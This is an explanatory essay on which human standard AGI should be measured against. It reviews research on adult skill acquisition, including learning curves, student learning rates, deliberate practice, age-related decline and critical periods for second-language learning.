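# Measuring General AI Against How Humans Really Learn

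## What it means to measure AI against a human learner

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with human-level ability across a broad range of tasks. Definitions differ on which humans to compare it with, which tasks count, and whether the system must already have a skill or only be able to learn it. Its opposite is narrow AI, such as a chess program that beats every human player but can do nothing else.

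*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that could rival the human brain and be used in almost any operation that would normally need human intelligence. A few years later the AI researcher Shane Legg, who did not know of Gubrud's paper, suggested the same term as the title for a book on broadly capable AI that Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that the working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial and that Legg's suggestion was better than the alternatives. The book's definition emphasized that an AGI should be able to learn to solve problems it did not know about when it was built.

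The term has since moved from a small research community into company announcements. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that no generally accepted test for AGI exists.

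### Why a human is the usual standard

Researchers compare AI with people partly because humans are "the only existing example of general intelligence" (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025, *A Definition of AGI*). In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) note that such comparisons also help to show when AI can automate work that people now do. They help policymakers and the public to judge risks too, because everyone has some sense of what people can and cannot do.

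Goertzel questions the attention given to the human level, which he calls "an arbitrary point" in an interview with Musser for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. The article distinguishes how able a system is from how general it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but, on one view, already general. Comparing AI with a person tends to combine the two, since a person has both a level of ability and a breadth of it.

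The human standard is the person or group an AI is compared with in a definition, test, forecast or safety rule. Saying "a human" does not specify which one. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) calls the comparison class ill-defined because people differ so much in culture, schooling, personal history and access to tools, and concludes that "human-level" is a sociological comparison that cannot serve as a theoretical definition. That seems too strong for practical purposes, since one can always name the people and test them, but the criticism is fair when they are left unnamed. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on AI and games, describes AGI as a machine able to perform any intellectual task that a human can, then adds that very few humans are equally good at every kind of intelligence. "A human" in that definition could mean any given person or whoever is best at the task, and these are very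 different standards.

### Three meanings of "humans can learn anything"

Claims about human learning can be loose in the same way. The Hechinger Report's *The myth of the quick learner*, an article about a 2023 study of how students progress with practice, raises the hope that "anyone can learn anything they want" with well-designed exercises and some effort. Statements like this can mean at least three things.

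The claim that humans can learn any skill can mean three things. The first is that for every human skill, some human has mastered it. This is close to true by definition, but it doesn't show what any particular person can learn. The second is that a given person could master a given skill with years of training. This is a claim about potential, and whether it is true may depend on the person, the skill and the age at which training starts. The third is about what a typical adult does learn in the hours left over from work and family, which tests and surveys can measure.

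Even if every skill is held by someone, it does not follow that any one person has every skill, though the two claims are easy to confuse. Similarly, every raffle ticket can have an owner without one person owning them all. Nor does the ability to learn any one of several skills imply the ability to learn them all. Suppose someone could become a surgeon, a concert pianist, a patent lawyer or a structural engineer, and each would take ten years of full-time training. Becoming all four would take forty years, not counting the time needed to maintain the earlier skills.

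Vocabulary gives a rough idea of how much less one person knows than people know collectively. *How Many Words Do We Know?* (Brysbaert, Stevens and colleagues, 2016) cites a count of about 208,000 distinct words and fixed phrases in one very large English dictionary, excluding names and inflected forms. Somebody must know each of them, because the dictionary's editors were able to define it. The paper estimates that the average 20-year-old native speaker of American English knows about 42,000 words and learns another 6,000 or so by age 60. Even the total at 60 is less than a quarter of the dictionary's count, though the two counts use different word lists, and "knowing" a word here can mean only recognizing that it exists. How much one person could learn is much harder to estimate. The top 5 percent of 20-year-olds know about 52,000 words, but that only measures what they have learned so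 far, and nobody has run an experiment to find the limit.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish the everyday competence of an average educated person from humanity's capacity to specialize in "any" task, from medicine to plumbing. They argue that neither is truly general. An average educated person cannot play chess like a grandmaster. Even Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever, plays far worse than programs that are not especially hard to write, which shows that human adaptation has limits even in the best specialists.

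Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that the brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Much of the disagreement is over whether to count those limits. Hassabis and Musk may well be right about a brain with unlimited time, but that wouldn't help predict how a 45-year-old accountant will do in a two-year organic chemistry course.

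### The idealized generalist and the realistic learner

The idealized generalist, at one end of this range, is an imagined person who can learn any human skill to a high level and carry learning freely between fields. The realistic learner, at the other end, is an actual adult of a particular age, with a measured learning speed, limited time and limited transfer from one field to another. Few researchers would defend the idealized generalist as a description of a real person, and Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly rule out the combined knowledge and skills of all educated people as their standard. The idealized generalist usually enters comparisons by accident, when someone treats a statement about many people as a statement about one person.

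In *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (November 2026), Lee, Zhang and colleagues want language models to learn more from less text, and they open with how efficiently humans do it. They generously estimate that a person meets 1.4 billion tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes) in ten years. In that time, they add, a teenager can become a professional in mathematics, chess, rocket science or programming, among other fields.

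Each item on the list is true of some teenager. No one person has all of these careers, and most teenagers end up in none of them. The "or" keeps the sentence accurate, but a reader in a hurry pictures a single young learner who could enter any of these careers with the same ten years of experience.

The figure for experience, 1.4 billion tokens, also describes an unlikely person. It rests on work by Brysbaert and colleagues, whose highest estimate assumes someone who reads 300 words a minute for 16 hours a day, or 105 million words a year. Ten years of that is 1.05 billion words, which presumably became 1.4 billion tokens at the usual rate of about four tokens to three words. Someone who gets all their language from conversation takes in about 11.7 million words a year, a ninth as much. The comparison therefore combines the achievements of several different people with the intake of a reader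 who hardly exists.

None of this undermines the argument about efficiency, because one career is enough to make it. A single programmer learned from 1.4 billion tokens, while Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, took 12 trillion tokens to train, as Lee and colleagues mention. That is some 8,600 times as many. But it is a mistake to credit one person with both the efficiency of one specialist and the breadth of all specialists, because the four careers took four people, and so up to 5.6 billion tokens.

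### Having a skill and being able to acquire one

Having a skill is different from being able to acquire it. A locksmith can open a jammed door now, while a neighbour who can't yet do it could learn in a month. In people, skill and the ability to acquire it are good evidence for each other. Nobody is born knowing chess, so anyone who plays it well must have learned it. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that this is why we take strong play as a sign of intelligence in a person.

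The same inference fails for a machine. Its developers can write the skill in by hand or produce it with practically unlimited training data, and the result may be unable to learn anything further. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it needed. He also says that a strong human player's chess reflects a general ability to acquire many other skills in the same way, a claim that deserves some caution. Playing chess well shows that a person could learn chess, but how well the same person would learn surgery or Mandarin is an empirical question, and assuming the answer reintroduces the idealized generalist.

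For AI systems, a further distinction is whether learning lasts. In-context learning is a model's adaptation to material in its current input, without any change to its weights, the numbers set during training. The adaptation is lost when the material is removed, much as a house guest who relies on a note to work the shower is stuck without it. Continual learning means gaining lasting new skills and knowledge over time without losing old ones. For example, a nurse who moves to a new ward learns its routines but can still cover a shift on the old one.

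### How to measure learning

Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Someone who plays a new card game sensibly after five hands is more sample-efficient than someone who needs fifty. Researchers measure it by fixing the level and counting the experience. Lee and colleagues did this with models that pause to reprocess what they have just read, a step they call sleep. An ordinary model needed 2.39 times as much preceding text as one of these models to predict unfamiliar computer code equally accurately.

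Learning rate is the improvement in performance per practice opportunity or per unit of experience. A learner driver who stalls ten times in the first lesson, eight in the second and six in the third is improving by two stalls a lesson. People with the same learning rate can still differ in how much practice they need, because they start from different places. If a score begins at *s* and rises by a steady *r* points with each practice session, the number of sessions needed to reach a target *T* is

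*n* = (*T* − *s*) / *r*

If students gain 5 points a session, one who starts at 70 needs 4 sessions to reach 90, and one who starts at 40 needs 10. This is only a sketch, because real students don't improve at a constant rate.

In the 2023 study behind the slogan "anyone can learn anything", the psychologist Ken Koedinger and his team reported that students began at very different levels and then improved at much the same rate. *The "Astonishing Regularity" Revisited* (Lee, Lichand and colleagues, 2026) re-examines how far such estimates of learning rate depend on the length of the practice sequences. Even if the finding holds, similar progress on course exercises does not show that anyone can learn anything.

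Transfer is the effect of learning one thing on performance at another. Near transfer is improvement on tasks closely similar to the one practised, as when someone who drives a small car soon learns to drive a van. Far transfer is improvement on tasks that share little with it, as would happen if years of studying chess helped someone write better business plans. Transfer can be wider or narrower than expected. According to the National Research Council's *Learning and Transfer* (2000), one student who had trained hard at remembering strings of digits went back to about seven items when the test switched to letters. There is no single agreed scale from near to far. *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002) sets out nine dimensions along which the practised task and the new one can differ, and attributes a century of unresolved argument to researchers' failure to specify them.

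A human baseline is the measured performance of a specified sample of people on the same test that an AI takes. How well the AI compares depends on who is in the sample, just as the same mile time may be fast for a club of pensioners but slow for a university team. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education, tested under the same conditions as the AI.

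*TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in designing experiments, uses a quite different sample: 24 people with research experience directly related to their tasks, who were paid to read up on the field beforehand. At least two people attempted each task, and the best human attempt is the baseline. This suits a comparison with top experts, but the overall baseline may be higher than any one person's average. For example, if one expert scores 90 and 50 on two tasks and another scores 50 and 90, each averages 70, while the baseline averages 90.

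Two more terms come from AI safety. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer's safety framework requires stronger safeguards. Some thresholds refer to what a human worker can do, others to uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with an AI than with other resources. For a cook, the uplift from an AI assistant is the difference between the dinner they make with its help and the one they would have made from a recipe book.

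Definitions of AGI, tests of AI systems, forecasts of AGI's arrival and safety thresholds all rely on some human standard, whether or not anyone states it. How does each change if that standard is a real adult with a specific age, specific training and limited time each week?

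## How adults gain skill with practice

Adults are usually slow at a new skill to begin with. A learner driver thinks about the clutch, the mirror and the gear lever one at a time, and a year later can hold a conversation while using all three. The psychologists Paul Fitts and Michael Posner divided this change into three stages in 1967. In the cognitive stage, the learner works out what the task requires and which actions to take. In the associative stage, they try variations, put the parts together and make fewer mistakes. In the autonomous stage, they perform quickly and with little conscious effort.

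*Health Information Literacy and Competencies of Information Age Students* summarizes the cognitive psychologist John Anderson's theory that people first gather facts about a task, then combine them into fixed sequences of steps, and finally run the sequences without consulting the facts. The basic unit is an if-then rule, such as "if the car ahead brakes, then brake". In *Problem Solving and Learning* (Anderson, 1993), he adds that rules grow stronger with use, which is why people keep improving after they know what to do. But people who rely on the fixed sequences find it harder to notice feedback along the way and change their approach.

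Mental arithmetic is a simple example. *Parameter Inference for Computational Cognitive Models with Approximate Bayesian Computation* describes Tenison and Anderson's computer model of people who solve the same problems repeatedly. In the model, people first calculate the answer, later remember it, and finally press the right keys as soon as they recognize the problem.

The stages are a useful description, but the evidence for exactly three is weak. *C-SMB 2.0*, a theory of how people learn sequences of key presses, calls the original model "a loose interpretation of everyday observations" and of data on aimed movements. It has four phases, and the first lasts only 10 to 20 attempts. *Fundamental processes in sensorimotor learning* questions whether learners move through the stages one after another. A tennis player may be thinking about her wrist, adjusting how hard she swings and drawing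 on old badminton lessons during the same rally.

### The shape of a learning curve

Practice usually brings large gains at first and smaller ones later. In 1981 Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom proposed that the time people take on a task follows a power law:

*T*(*n*) = *a* · *n*^(−*b*)

Here *T*(*n*) is the time taken on attempt *n*, *a* is the time for the first attempt, and *b* sets how steeply the time falls. If the first attempt takes 100 seconds and *b* is 0.5, the fourth takes 50 seconds, the sixteenth 25 and the sixty-fourth 12.5. The first halving takes three more attempts, and the third takes forty-eight.

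The main rival is an exponential curve:

*T*(*n*) = *c* + *d* · *e*^(−*rn*)

In this formula, *c* is the best time the learner will ever reach, *d* is how far above it they start, and *r* is the rate of learning. On an exponential curve, a learner closes the same fraction of the remaining gap with every attempt, for example 20 percent. On a power curve, that fraction shrinks as practice continues.

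Newell and Rosenbloom compared power-law and exponential curves on 15 experiments, and the power law fitted better in every one. But they had averaged each experiment's results across participants, and averaging can produce a curve that looks like a power law even when each person's curve is exponential.

Suppose two people each start 100 seconds above their best possible time. One cuts the gap in half with each session and the other cuts it by a tenth. After one session their gaps are 50 and 90 seconds, so the average gap has fallen by 30 percent, from 100 to 70. By the sixth session the fast learner has almost nothing left to gain, and the average falls by only 12 percent in that session. In the eleventh it falls by 10 percent. Judged by the average, learning seems to slow down as a power law predicts, although neither person's own rate has changed.

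Evans, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Refining the Law of Practice*, avoided this problem by modelling each participant's results separately while pooling information across participants. Some form of exponential curve was the best model for 15 of 17 datasets, which ranged from memory search to mental arithmetic. In 13 of the 17, the best model also included a slow start before the rapid gains.

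The choice of curve matters most when someone extends it beyond the data. For one participant learning a sequence of key presses, the exponential curve implied a typical time of 1.71 seconds after very long practice, while the power curve implied 0.11 seconds, which is hardly believable for a whole sequence.

Even the exponential curve is smoother than many people's actual progress. In *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, Donner and Hardy (2015) examined 25,280 individual curves, each with 500 measurements, from four cognitive tasks. Several power curves joined end to end fitted much better than a single power curve. At the joins, performance typically dropped briefly and then rose above its earlier level, as one would expect if people were switching to a better method they had not yet mastered.

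Learners can also stop improving for long periods. In the 1890s, William Bryan and Noble Harter found that trainee telegraphists improved steadily at receiving Morse code for three or four months, made almost no progress for about two more, and then began to improve again. According to Evans and colleagues, such plateaus tend to disappear in experiments where people can rest and are told the best strategy at the start. Adults who teach themselves a skill in the evenings often have neither advantage. Concluding from a plateau that someone has reached their limit is therefore risky, as is predicting an individual's progress from a group's smooth curve.

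### Do people learn at the same rate?

These experiments mostly measure how fast people give answers they can already get right. Students often get answers wrong, so Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues (2023), in *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate*, measured accuracy instead. They assembled 27 datasets from tutoring programs, online courses and educational games, with 1.3 million observations of 6,946 learners. The courses covered mathematics, science and languages, from late elementary school to college. Students had usually read a text or attended a lecture before practising, and the programs gave them immediate feedback on mistakes.

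The researchers divided each course into small skills. To work out 30 − 2 × 8, for example, a student has to know that multiplication comes first, but a student who works from left to right will still get 2 × 8 − 30 right. Practicing the second problem may therefore do little to help with the first. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate each student's starting level and learning rate.

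The model expresses accuracy in log odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one:

*L*(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

A student who already gets most answers right has little room to gain more percentage points, and log odds allow for this. A steady learner's log odds rise in a straight line, even though their percentage score rises more and more slowly.

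After the initial teaching, the typical student got about 65 percent of answers right. Those in the lower half started at about 55 percent and those in the upper half at about 75 percent. The typical gain was close to 0.1 log odds per opportunity, which is worth between 2 and 2.5 percentage points to a student at 65 percent. The researchers' standard for mastery was 80 percent. The number of opportunities needed to reach it is again the distance to the target divided by the learning rate, now in log odds:

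*n* = (*L*(0.80) − *L*(start)) / 0.1

- From 55 percent: (1.39 − 0.20) / 0.1, or about 12 opportunities.
- From 75 percent: (1.39 − 1.10) / 0.1, or about 3 opportunities.

The paper's own medians are slightly higher, at 13.13 and 3.66, because the researchers did the calculation separately for each dataset, using that dataset's learning rate.

These differences in starting level can distort a test of learning. After ten opportunities at the same rate, the student who began at 55 percent reaches 77 percent, a gain of 22 points, and the one who began at 75 percent reaches 89 percent, a gain of 14. A benchmark that reported points gained would make the weaker student look like the faster learner, and one that reported only final scores would make the stronger student look faster, even though both learn at the same rate.

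Learning rates differed surprisingly little between students. From the same starting level, a typical slower learner needed 7.89 practice opportunities to reach 80 percent and a typical faster one needed 6.94. The rates varied about seven times as much between skills as between students. The number of practice opportunities also predicted performance much better than the time since a student first encountered the skill. Years of experience may therefore be a poor guide to someone's skill unless we also know how much they practised.

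Koedinger and colleagues conclude that anyone with good learning conditions who puts in enough practice "will master advanced level calculus". This conclusion goes well beyond their data, which cover hours or weeks of students' work in courses they were already taking. Most of the 27 datasets come from schools and only 11 from colleges, so they provide little evidence about how learning changes with age.

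### Replications and objections

Other researchers found the same pattern when they applied the same kind of model to new data. *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"* (Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali, 2024) studied more than 15,000 students on six mathematics topics in MATHia, a tutoring program made by Carnegie Learning, where all three researchers work. Average gains ranged from 0.16 to 0.48 log odds per opportunity across topics, and students again differed much more in where they started than in how fast they improved.

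Their learning rates were more alike on some topics than on others. The gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles was less than 4 percent of the average rate for the area of composite figures, but about a quarter of the average for the parts of quadrilaterals. Some of the model's estimates were also very imprecise, and Simpson and colleagues caution against accepting its results without further tests. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* reports a similar pattern from more than 612,000 interactions with an online chemistry course at two-year colleges. Students' preparation in mathematics strongly affected what they knew at the start but hardly affected how fast they learned.

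Justin Skycak, who has taught accelerated mathematics to schoolchildren, objects in *Critique of Paper* that the model counts only what students learn after the lecture or reading. Suppose two students know equally little before a lecture. One understands most of it and then needs three practice questions, while the other understands less and needs twelve. Most people would say the first learns faster, but the model can give both the same learning rate and attribute the difference to initial knowledge.

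Skycak tutored a gifted boy who solved about 400 calculus problems in a year and earned the top mark of 5 on a university-level exam. Skycak's class of five worked through about 4,000 questions and averaged 3.6. This is weak evidence about people in general, because he chose an exceptional student with whom he had already discussed mathematics every week for three years. He also says that many of his students forgot a new topic within days unless they reviewed it, while the boy remembered most of it a week or two later. A learning rate based on success during practice doesn't show how long the learning lasts.

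Koedinger and colleagues instead favour the explanation that some students start ahead because they have had more relevant experience, such as talking about fractions with a parent while making pancakes. They cite an experiment on mentally rotating shapes, in which the learning curves of children and adults matched if one assumed the adults had already had about 2,000 more chances to practise. This shows that earlier experience could explain a large gap, but not that it does so in a classroom. Testing students both before and after the lecture would help distinguish the two explanations. Until then, Skycak's objection seems to me a good reason not to treat equal gains during practice as equal ability to learn.

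A second problem is that long practice sequences dominated the data behind the estimate. In *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026) obtained 26 of the 27 original datasets and reproduced the published results. They then noticed that some students had attempted a skill a handful of times and others several hundred times. In one college course, 16 percent of the sequences supplied 80 percent of the observations.

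The model fits a straight line to each student's progress. If learning slows with practice, the line for a student's first 5 attempts will be steeper than the line for another student's 300, even if both learn identically. Tutoring programs also tend to move students on once they have mastered a skill, so fast learners may have shorter records.

When Lee and colleagues kept only the first ten attempts at each skill, the estimated spread in learning rates rose by a median of 118 percent across the 20 datasets they could use. The average learning rate also rose, by a median of 18 percent, so the spread relative to the average rose by perhaps 85 percent. The spread in starting levels barely changed. They do not conclude that students learn at very different rates, since the shorter records do not necessarily give more accurate estimates. But the claim that everyone learns at nearly the same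 rate now looks much less secure than the claim that people start at very different levels.

The first thing to record in a human baseline is each person's starting level. A single score on a first attempt mostly reflects what people already knew or could do. To measure learning, a test needs to give people several attempts with feedback, and the same number for everyone.

### Practice and expertise

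An expert has mastered many of these small skills and can use them together, which takes far longer than learning any one of them. The psychologist Anders Ericsson, who spent much of his career studying how people become experts, emphasized deliberate practice. This is training designed to improve particular parts of a performance, with feedback and usually with a teacher. A pianist gains experience by playing a favourite piece for an hour, but practising deliberately would mean spending that hour correcting the fingering of a difficult passage.

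Ericsson (2006) contrasts this account with the traditional view that experience and innate talent explain who excels. In *Expert Performance*, Ericsson and Charness argue that top performance depends mainly on acquired skills and physical adaptations. Elite performers typically start supervised practice very young and keep up high daily levels of practice for more than a decade. Ericsson estimated that high-level expertise takes roughly 10,000 hours and claimed there were no substantial exceptions.

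Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald challenged the importance he gave to practice in a 2014 meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many earlier ones. They estimated how much of the variance in performance, a measure of how widely people differ, deliberate practice could account for:

| Domain | Share of variance explained by deliberate practice |
|---|---|
| Games | 26% |
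| Music | 21% |
| Sports | 18% |
| Education | 4% |
| Professions | less than 1% |

If practice explains 26 percent of the differences in performance between people, the correlation between practice and performance is about 0.5. That is strong by the standards of psychology, but it leaves most of the differences unexplained. The rest includes talent, the quality of teaching, the age at which people started and errors in measuring practice and performance.

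The percentages describe differences within the groups that researchers studied, and most people in a profession have already had a great deal of training. The figure for professions therefore does not mean that practice contributes less than 1 percent of a surgeon's skill. If every surgeon in a hospital had trained for 15,000 hours, practice would explain none of the differences between them, even though none of them could operate without it.

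Ericsson objected that the meta-analysis counted many activities that did not meet his definition, such as practice without a teacher's guidance. His objection has some merit, but a narrow definition also makes his theory harder to test, because few people's records separate one kind of practice from another. Koedinger and colleagues note that the data on both sides come from few participants and rely largely on people's own reports of their practice. I think the evidence supports the conclusion that reaching a high level takes a lot of practice, but that the same amount of practice does not take everyone to the same level.

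Time is a serious constraint for a working adult. At 20 hours a week, 10,000 hours of practice takes nearly ten years. At five hours a week, which is a lot for someone with a job and small children, it takes more than 38 years.

Ericsson studied elite performers, so 10,000 hours is a poor estimate of the time needed to become a reliable bookkeeper or electrician. *Playing off the curve*, a study of chess players, cites Anderson's view that a meaningful educational outcome takes at least tens of hours. Most occupations presumably fall between these two figures, and the range is so wide that a comparison with "a trained human" means little unless we know how much training the person had.

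An afternoon-long test can measure how quickly people pick up a small new skill, provided it gives them feedback and enough attempts, but not how good they would be after five years in a profession. Benchmark designers who need a professional standard have to recruit people who already have that experience.

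## How learning ability changes with age

Someone with ten years of experience in a profession is rarely under 30, so testing experienced people usually means testing older ones. How much this matters depends on which abilities the test measures, because some begin to decline in early adulthood and others keep growing for decades.

Psychologists distinguish between fluid and crystallized ability. Fluid ability is reasoning about new problems without relying on earlier learning, such as finding the rule behind an unfamiliar series of shapes. Crystallized ability is accumulated knowledge, such as knowing what a mortgage is. Most real tasks need both.

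Hanushek, Kinne and colleagues (2025) report in *Age and cognitive skills* that research broadly finds that fluid abilities, such as attention, memory capacity and processing speed, start to decline in early adulthood. Vocabulary and general knowledge often increase until about 50 and then level off. Vocabulary may keep growing until 60, as Brysbaert and colleagues estimated for Americans. *Predictors of literacy in adulthood* cites a very large study of Dutch speakers in which age accounted for about 18 percent of the differences in vocabulary size and education for about 4 percent.

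### Why studies disagree about when decline begins

A cross-sectional study compares people of different ages at one time, while a longitudinal study tests the same people again as they get older. The two can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose everyone gains 5 points on a reading test between the ages of 25 and 45, but today's 45-year-olds had worse schooling than today's 25-year-olds and score 10 points lower than them at any given age. A researcher who tests both groups today will find the 45-year-olds 5 points behind. Reading will seem to decline with age, although all the 45-year-olds have improved since they were 25.

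In longitudinal studies, some people drop out, and those who return may do better because they have seen the test before. Following one group through adult life also takes decades.

Hanushek and colleagues compared the two approaches using a large international survey that tests adults aged 16 to 65 on everyday reading and mathematics. In the cross-sectional data from 25 countries, average scores began to fall in the late twenties to early thirties. Only Germany retested its participants, 3,263 of whom took the tests again after about three and a half years. The researchers calculated how much people of each age had gained or lost per year, then joined these changes into a single curve. On that curve, literacy peaked at 46 and numeracy at 41. Literacy then fell only slightly, while numeracy fell a good deal, but not below its level in the early twenties.

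The researchers also corrected for luck. Someone with a very low first score has probably had a bad day, and will tend to score higher next time without having learned anything. Someone with a very high first score will tend to score lower. Without this correction, people who often used mathematics appeared to lose numeracy after 40, but with it they did not.

The study did not follow anyone from age 16 to 65. Joining the changes into one curve assumes that people born at different times may have different levels of skill but change at the same rate at any given age. Two rounds of testing cannot show whether today's 25-year-olds will change at 60 the way today's 60-year-olds are changing. Still, the study is much better evidence about individual decline than a comparison of different people born forty years apart.

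### Skills that people keep using

The average curve combines two groups whose scores change differently with age. Hanushek and colleagues asked 2,497 employed people how often they did things like reading e-mails or calculating prices, at work and at home. Among those who used a skill more than the median worker, average scores rose steeply into their fifties and then levelled off, with no decline by 65. Among those who used it less, average scores began to decline in the mid-thirties.

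Using a skill at work was about twice as strongly associated with later gains as using it at home. Among white-collar workers over 40, only those who used a skill often improved, and the others showed no significant change. Women's numeracy was a partial exception, since it began to fall in their early thirties and depended less on how often they used mathematics.

The study can't establish that using a skill preserves it, because people who read a lot at work also differ in other ways. Workers who did all the listed reading activities at least monthly gained 0.108 standard deviations more in literacy per year than workers who did none. That difference fell by about half, to 0.055, once the researchers allowed for occupation, education and sex. A later decline in scores cannot have caused the earlier lack of use, because the researchers measured use first. Giving a 50-year-old warehouse worker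 more to read might help, but the study didn't test this.

Nor do rising literacy scores show how quickly people in their forties would learn something unfamiliar, such as Hungarian.

### Second-language grammar

People who start a language in childhood usually end up speaking it better than people who start as adults. Many researchers have explained this by a critical period, a stage of life when people learn something more successfully than they can later. *The Critical Period Hypothesis in Second Language Acquisition* mentions proposals that this period ends at age 12, 14, 15, 16 or 18.

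The disagreement arises partly because how well people end up speaking a language is poor evidence of how fast they could learn at a given age. Hartshorne, Tenenbaum and Pinker give an example in *A critical period for second language acquisition* (2018). Suppose that mastering a language takes ten years and that the ability to learn one collapses at 15. A child who starts at 5 has the full ten years, but one who starts at 8 has only seven. Anyone who started after 5 would end up less proficient, even though the ability to learn stayed the same until 15.

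The researchers needed a very large sample to separate the effects of current age, starting age and years of experience. They posted a ten-minute online grammar quiz that predicted each person's native language and dialect of English, and people shared it more than 300,000 times on Facebook. The final sample was 669,498 people. They then fitted a model in which learners approach mastery along an exponential curve, at a rate that stays constant until some age and can then fall. In the best-fitting version, the rate began to fall at age 17.4.

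Even native speakers kept improving until about 30, although most of their progress came in the first 10 to 20 years. People had to start by about 10 to 12 to reach a native level, because those who started later had too little time before their learning slowed. But a native level is a demanding standard. People who began in their late twenties while living in an English-speaking country eventually did better on the quiz than seven-year-old native speakers.

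Adults learn a new language faster than children in the first few months, perhaps because they use conscious strategies and their knowledge of their first language. Likewise, in *Developmental changes in brain activation during novel grammar learning in 8-25-year-olds*, accuracy on a new grammar rose with age until 15 or 16 and then levelled off. An experiment lasting a few weeks would therefore miss children's later advantage, or even show adults ahead.

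Researchers still dispute whether there is a single cut-off at age 17.4. *More evidence from over 1.1 million subjects* (Chen and Hartshorne, 2021) enlarged the sample to 1,131,401 people and added a model that could better fit a gradual decline. It defined the critical age as the point where the learning rate had dropped to 95 percent of its original level. Its four analyses put that age between 17.9 and 18.3 years, with margins of error running from about 17 to 19.4.

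van der Slik, Schepens and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Period Claim Revisited*, reanalysed the original data by fitting the model to each type of learner separately. A continuous decline fitted better for people who spoke only English, for people bilingual from birth and for those who moved to an English-speaking country early. They found a break only among people who moved later, at 19.0, and people who learned English elsewhere, at 18.6. They interpret these breaks as effects of schooling and changes in people's lives, and not of a change in the brain.

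Tenenbaum, a member of the original team, told MIT News that the cause might be biological, or it might be that people leave home, start full-time work or specialize at university at about that age. Nearly doubling the sample makes the estimated age more precise but doesn't help to choose between these explanations. There is strong evidence that late starters reach a lower average level, but not that everyone's learning ability drops at the same age.

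### Movement and other practised skills

Laboratory studies of movement avoid some of these difficulties because researchers can give everyone the same practice. In *Older and younger adults differ in time course of skill acquisition*, Zvornik, Andersen and colleagues (2024) trained 16 people aged 18 to 35 and 20 people aged 60 to 80 to control two half-circles on a screen by pinching a sensor in each hand. The older group made more errors on the harder version, in which one hand had to squeeze more while the other relaxed.

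Training consisted of three blocks of 11.5 minutes. The younger adults made significant progress only in the first block, while the older adults continued to improve through the third. By the end, the two groups had reduced their errors by similar proportions. However, the study had so few participants that it could easily have missed a moderate difference between the groups.

In *GABA, Glx, and GSH in the cerebellum*, Van Malderen, Hehl and colleagues (2025) found that younger adults performed better than older adults on a coordination task and improved faster. The 25 younger and 25 older participants followed a moving dot, using one index finger to control sideways movement and the other to control height. In the harder conditions, one finger had to move three times as fast as the other.

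The complexity of the movements may explain part of the disagreement. Zvornik and colleagues note that younger and older adults tend to learn simple movements at similar rates, but there is often a gap for complex ones. Practice time may also explain some of it. Van Malderen's participants practised for about 11 minutes, roughly the length of one of Zvornik's three blocks, so the test may have ended when the older adults still had much of their improvement to make.

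Even a longer study can support more than one conclusion. In *Age-Related Differences in Motor Skill Transfer with Brief Memory Reactivation*, Tomlin, Johnson and Westlake (2024) had 40 people aged 65 to 84 trace a star with an upside-down computer mouse in their left hand. After an initial session, participants practised either three or ten times in each of five sessions, then took a final test two weeks after the start. The researchers compared their scores, which combined speed and accuracy, with those of younger adults from an earlier study.

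| Group | Starting score | Score after two weeks | Score with the untrained hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, 3 tries per session | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Older, 3 tries per session | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.006 |
| Younger, 10 tries per session | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Older, 10 tries per session | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.001 |

Every group gained about 0.03 points with the trained hand. The older adults gained more relative to where they started, but they finished at half the younger adults' level and did much worse with the other hand. Ten of them then continued for up to seven more sessions, and only one reached the younger adults' average. This does not prove they had hit a limit, because the typical participant would still have been slightly short of that average at their earlier pace.

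Measuring progress in milliseconds creates a similar problem. If one person's response time falls from 800 to 720 milliseconds and another's from 500 to 450, the first person's time has fallen by more milliseconds, but both have fallen by 10 percent. In *Is there more room to improve?*, Juhasz, Nemeth and Janacsek (2019) tested 270 people aged 7 to 85, who pressed keys to match the position of a picture on a screen. Older adults sped up by more milliseconds than younger adults, but this advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for older adults' slower responses.

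The positions also followed a partly hidden pattern, which people could learn without noticing it. This kind of learning declined gradually with age, whereas the other kind in the same task showed little age difference. A person's speed had no apparent effect on how well they learned the pattern.

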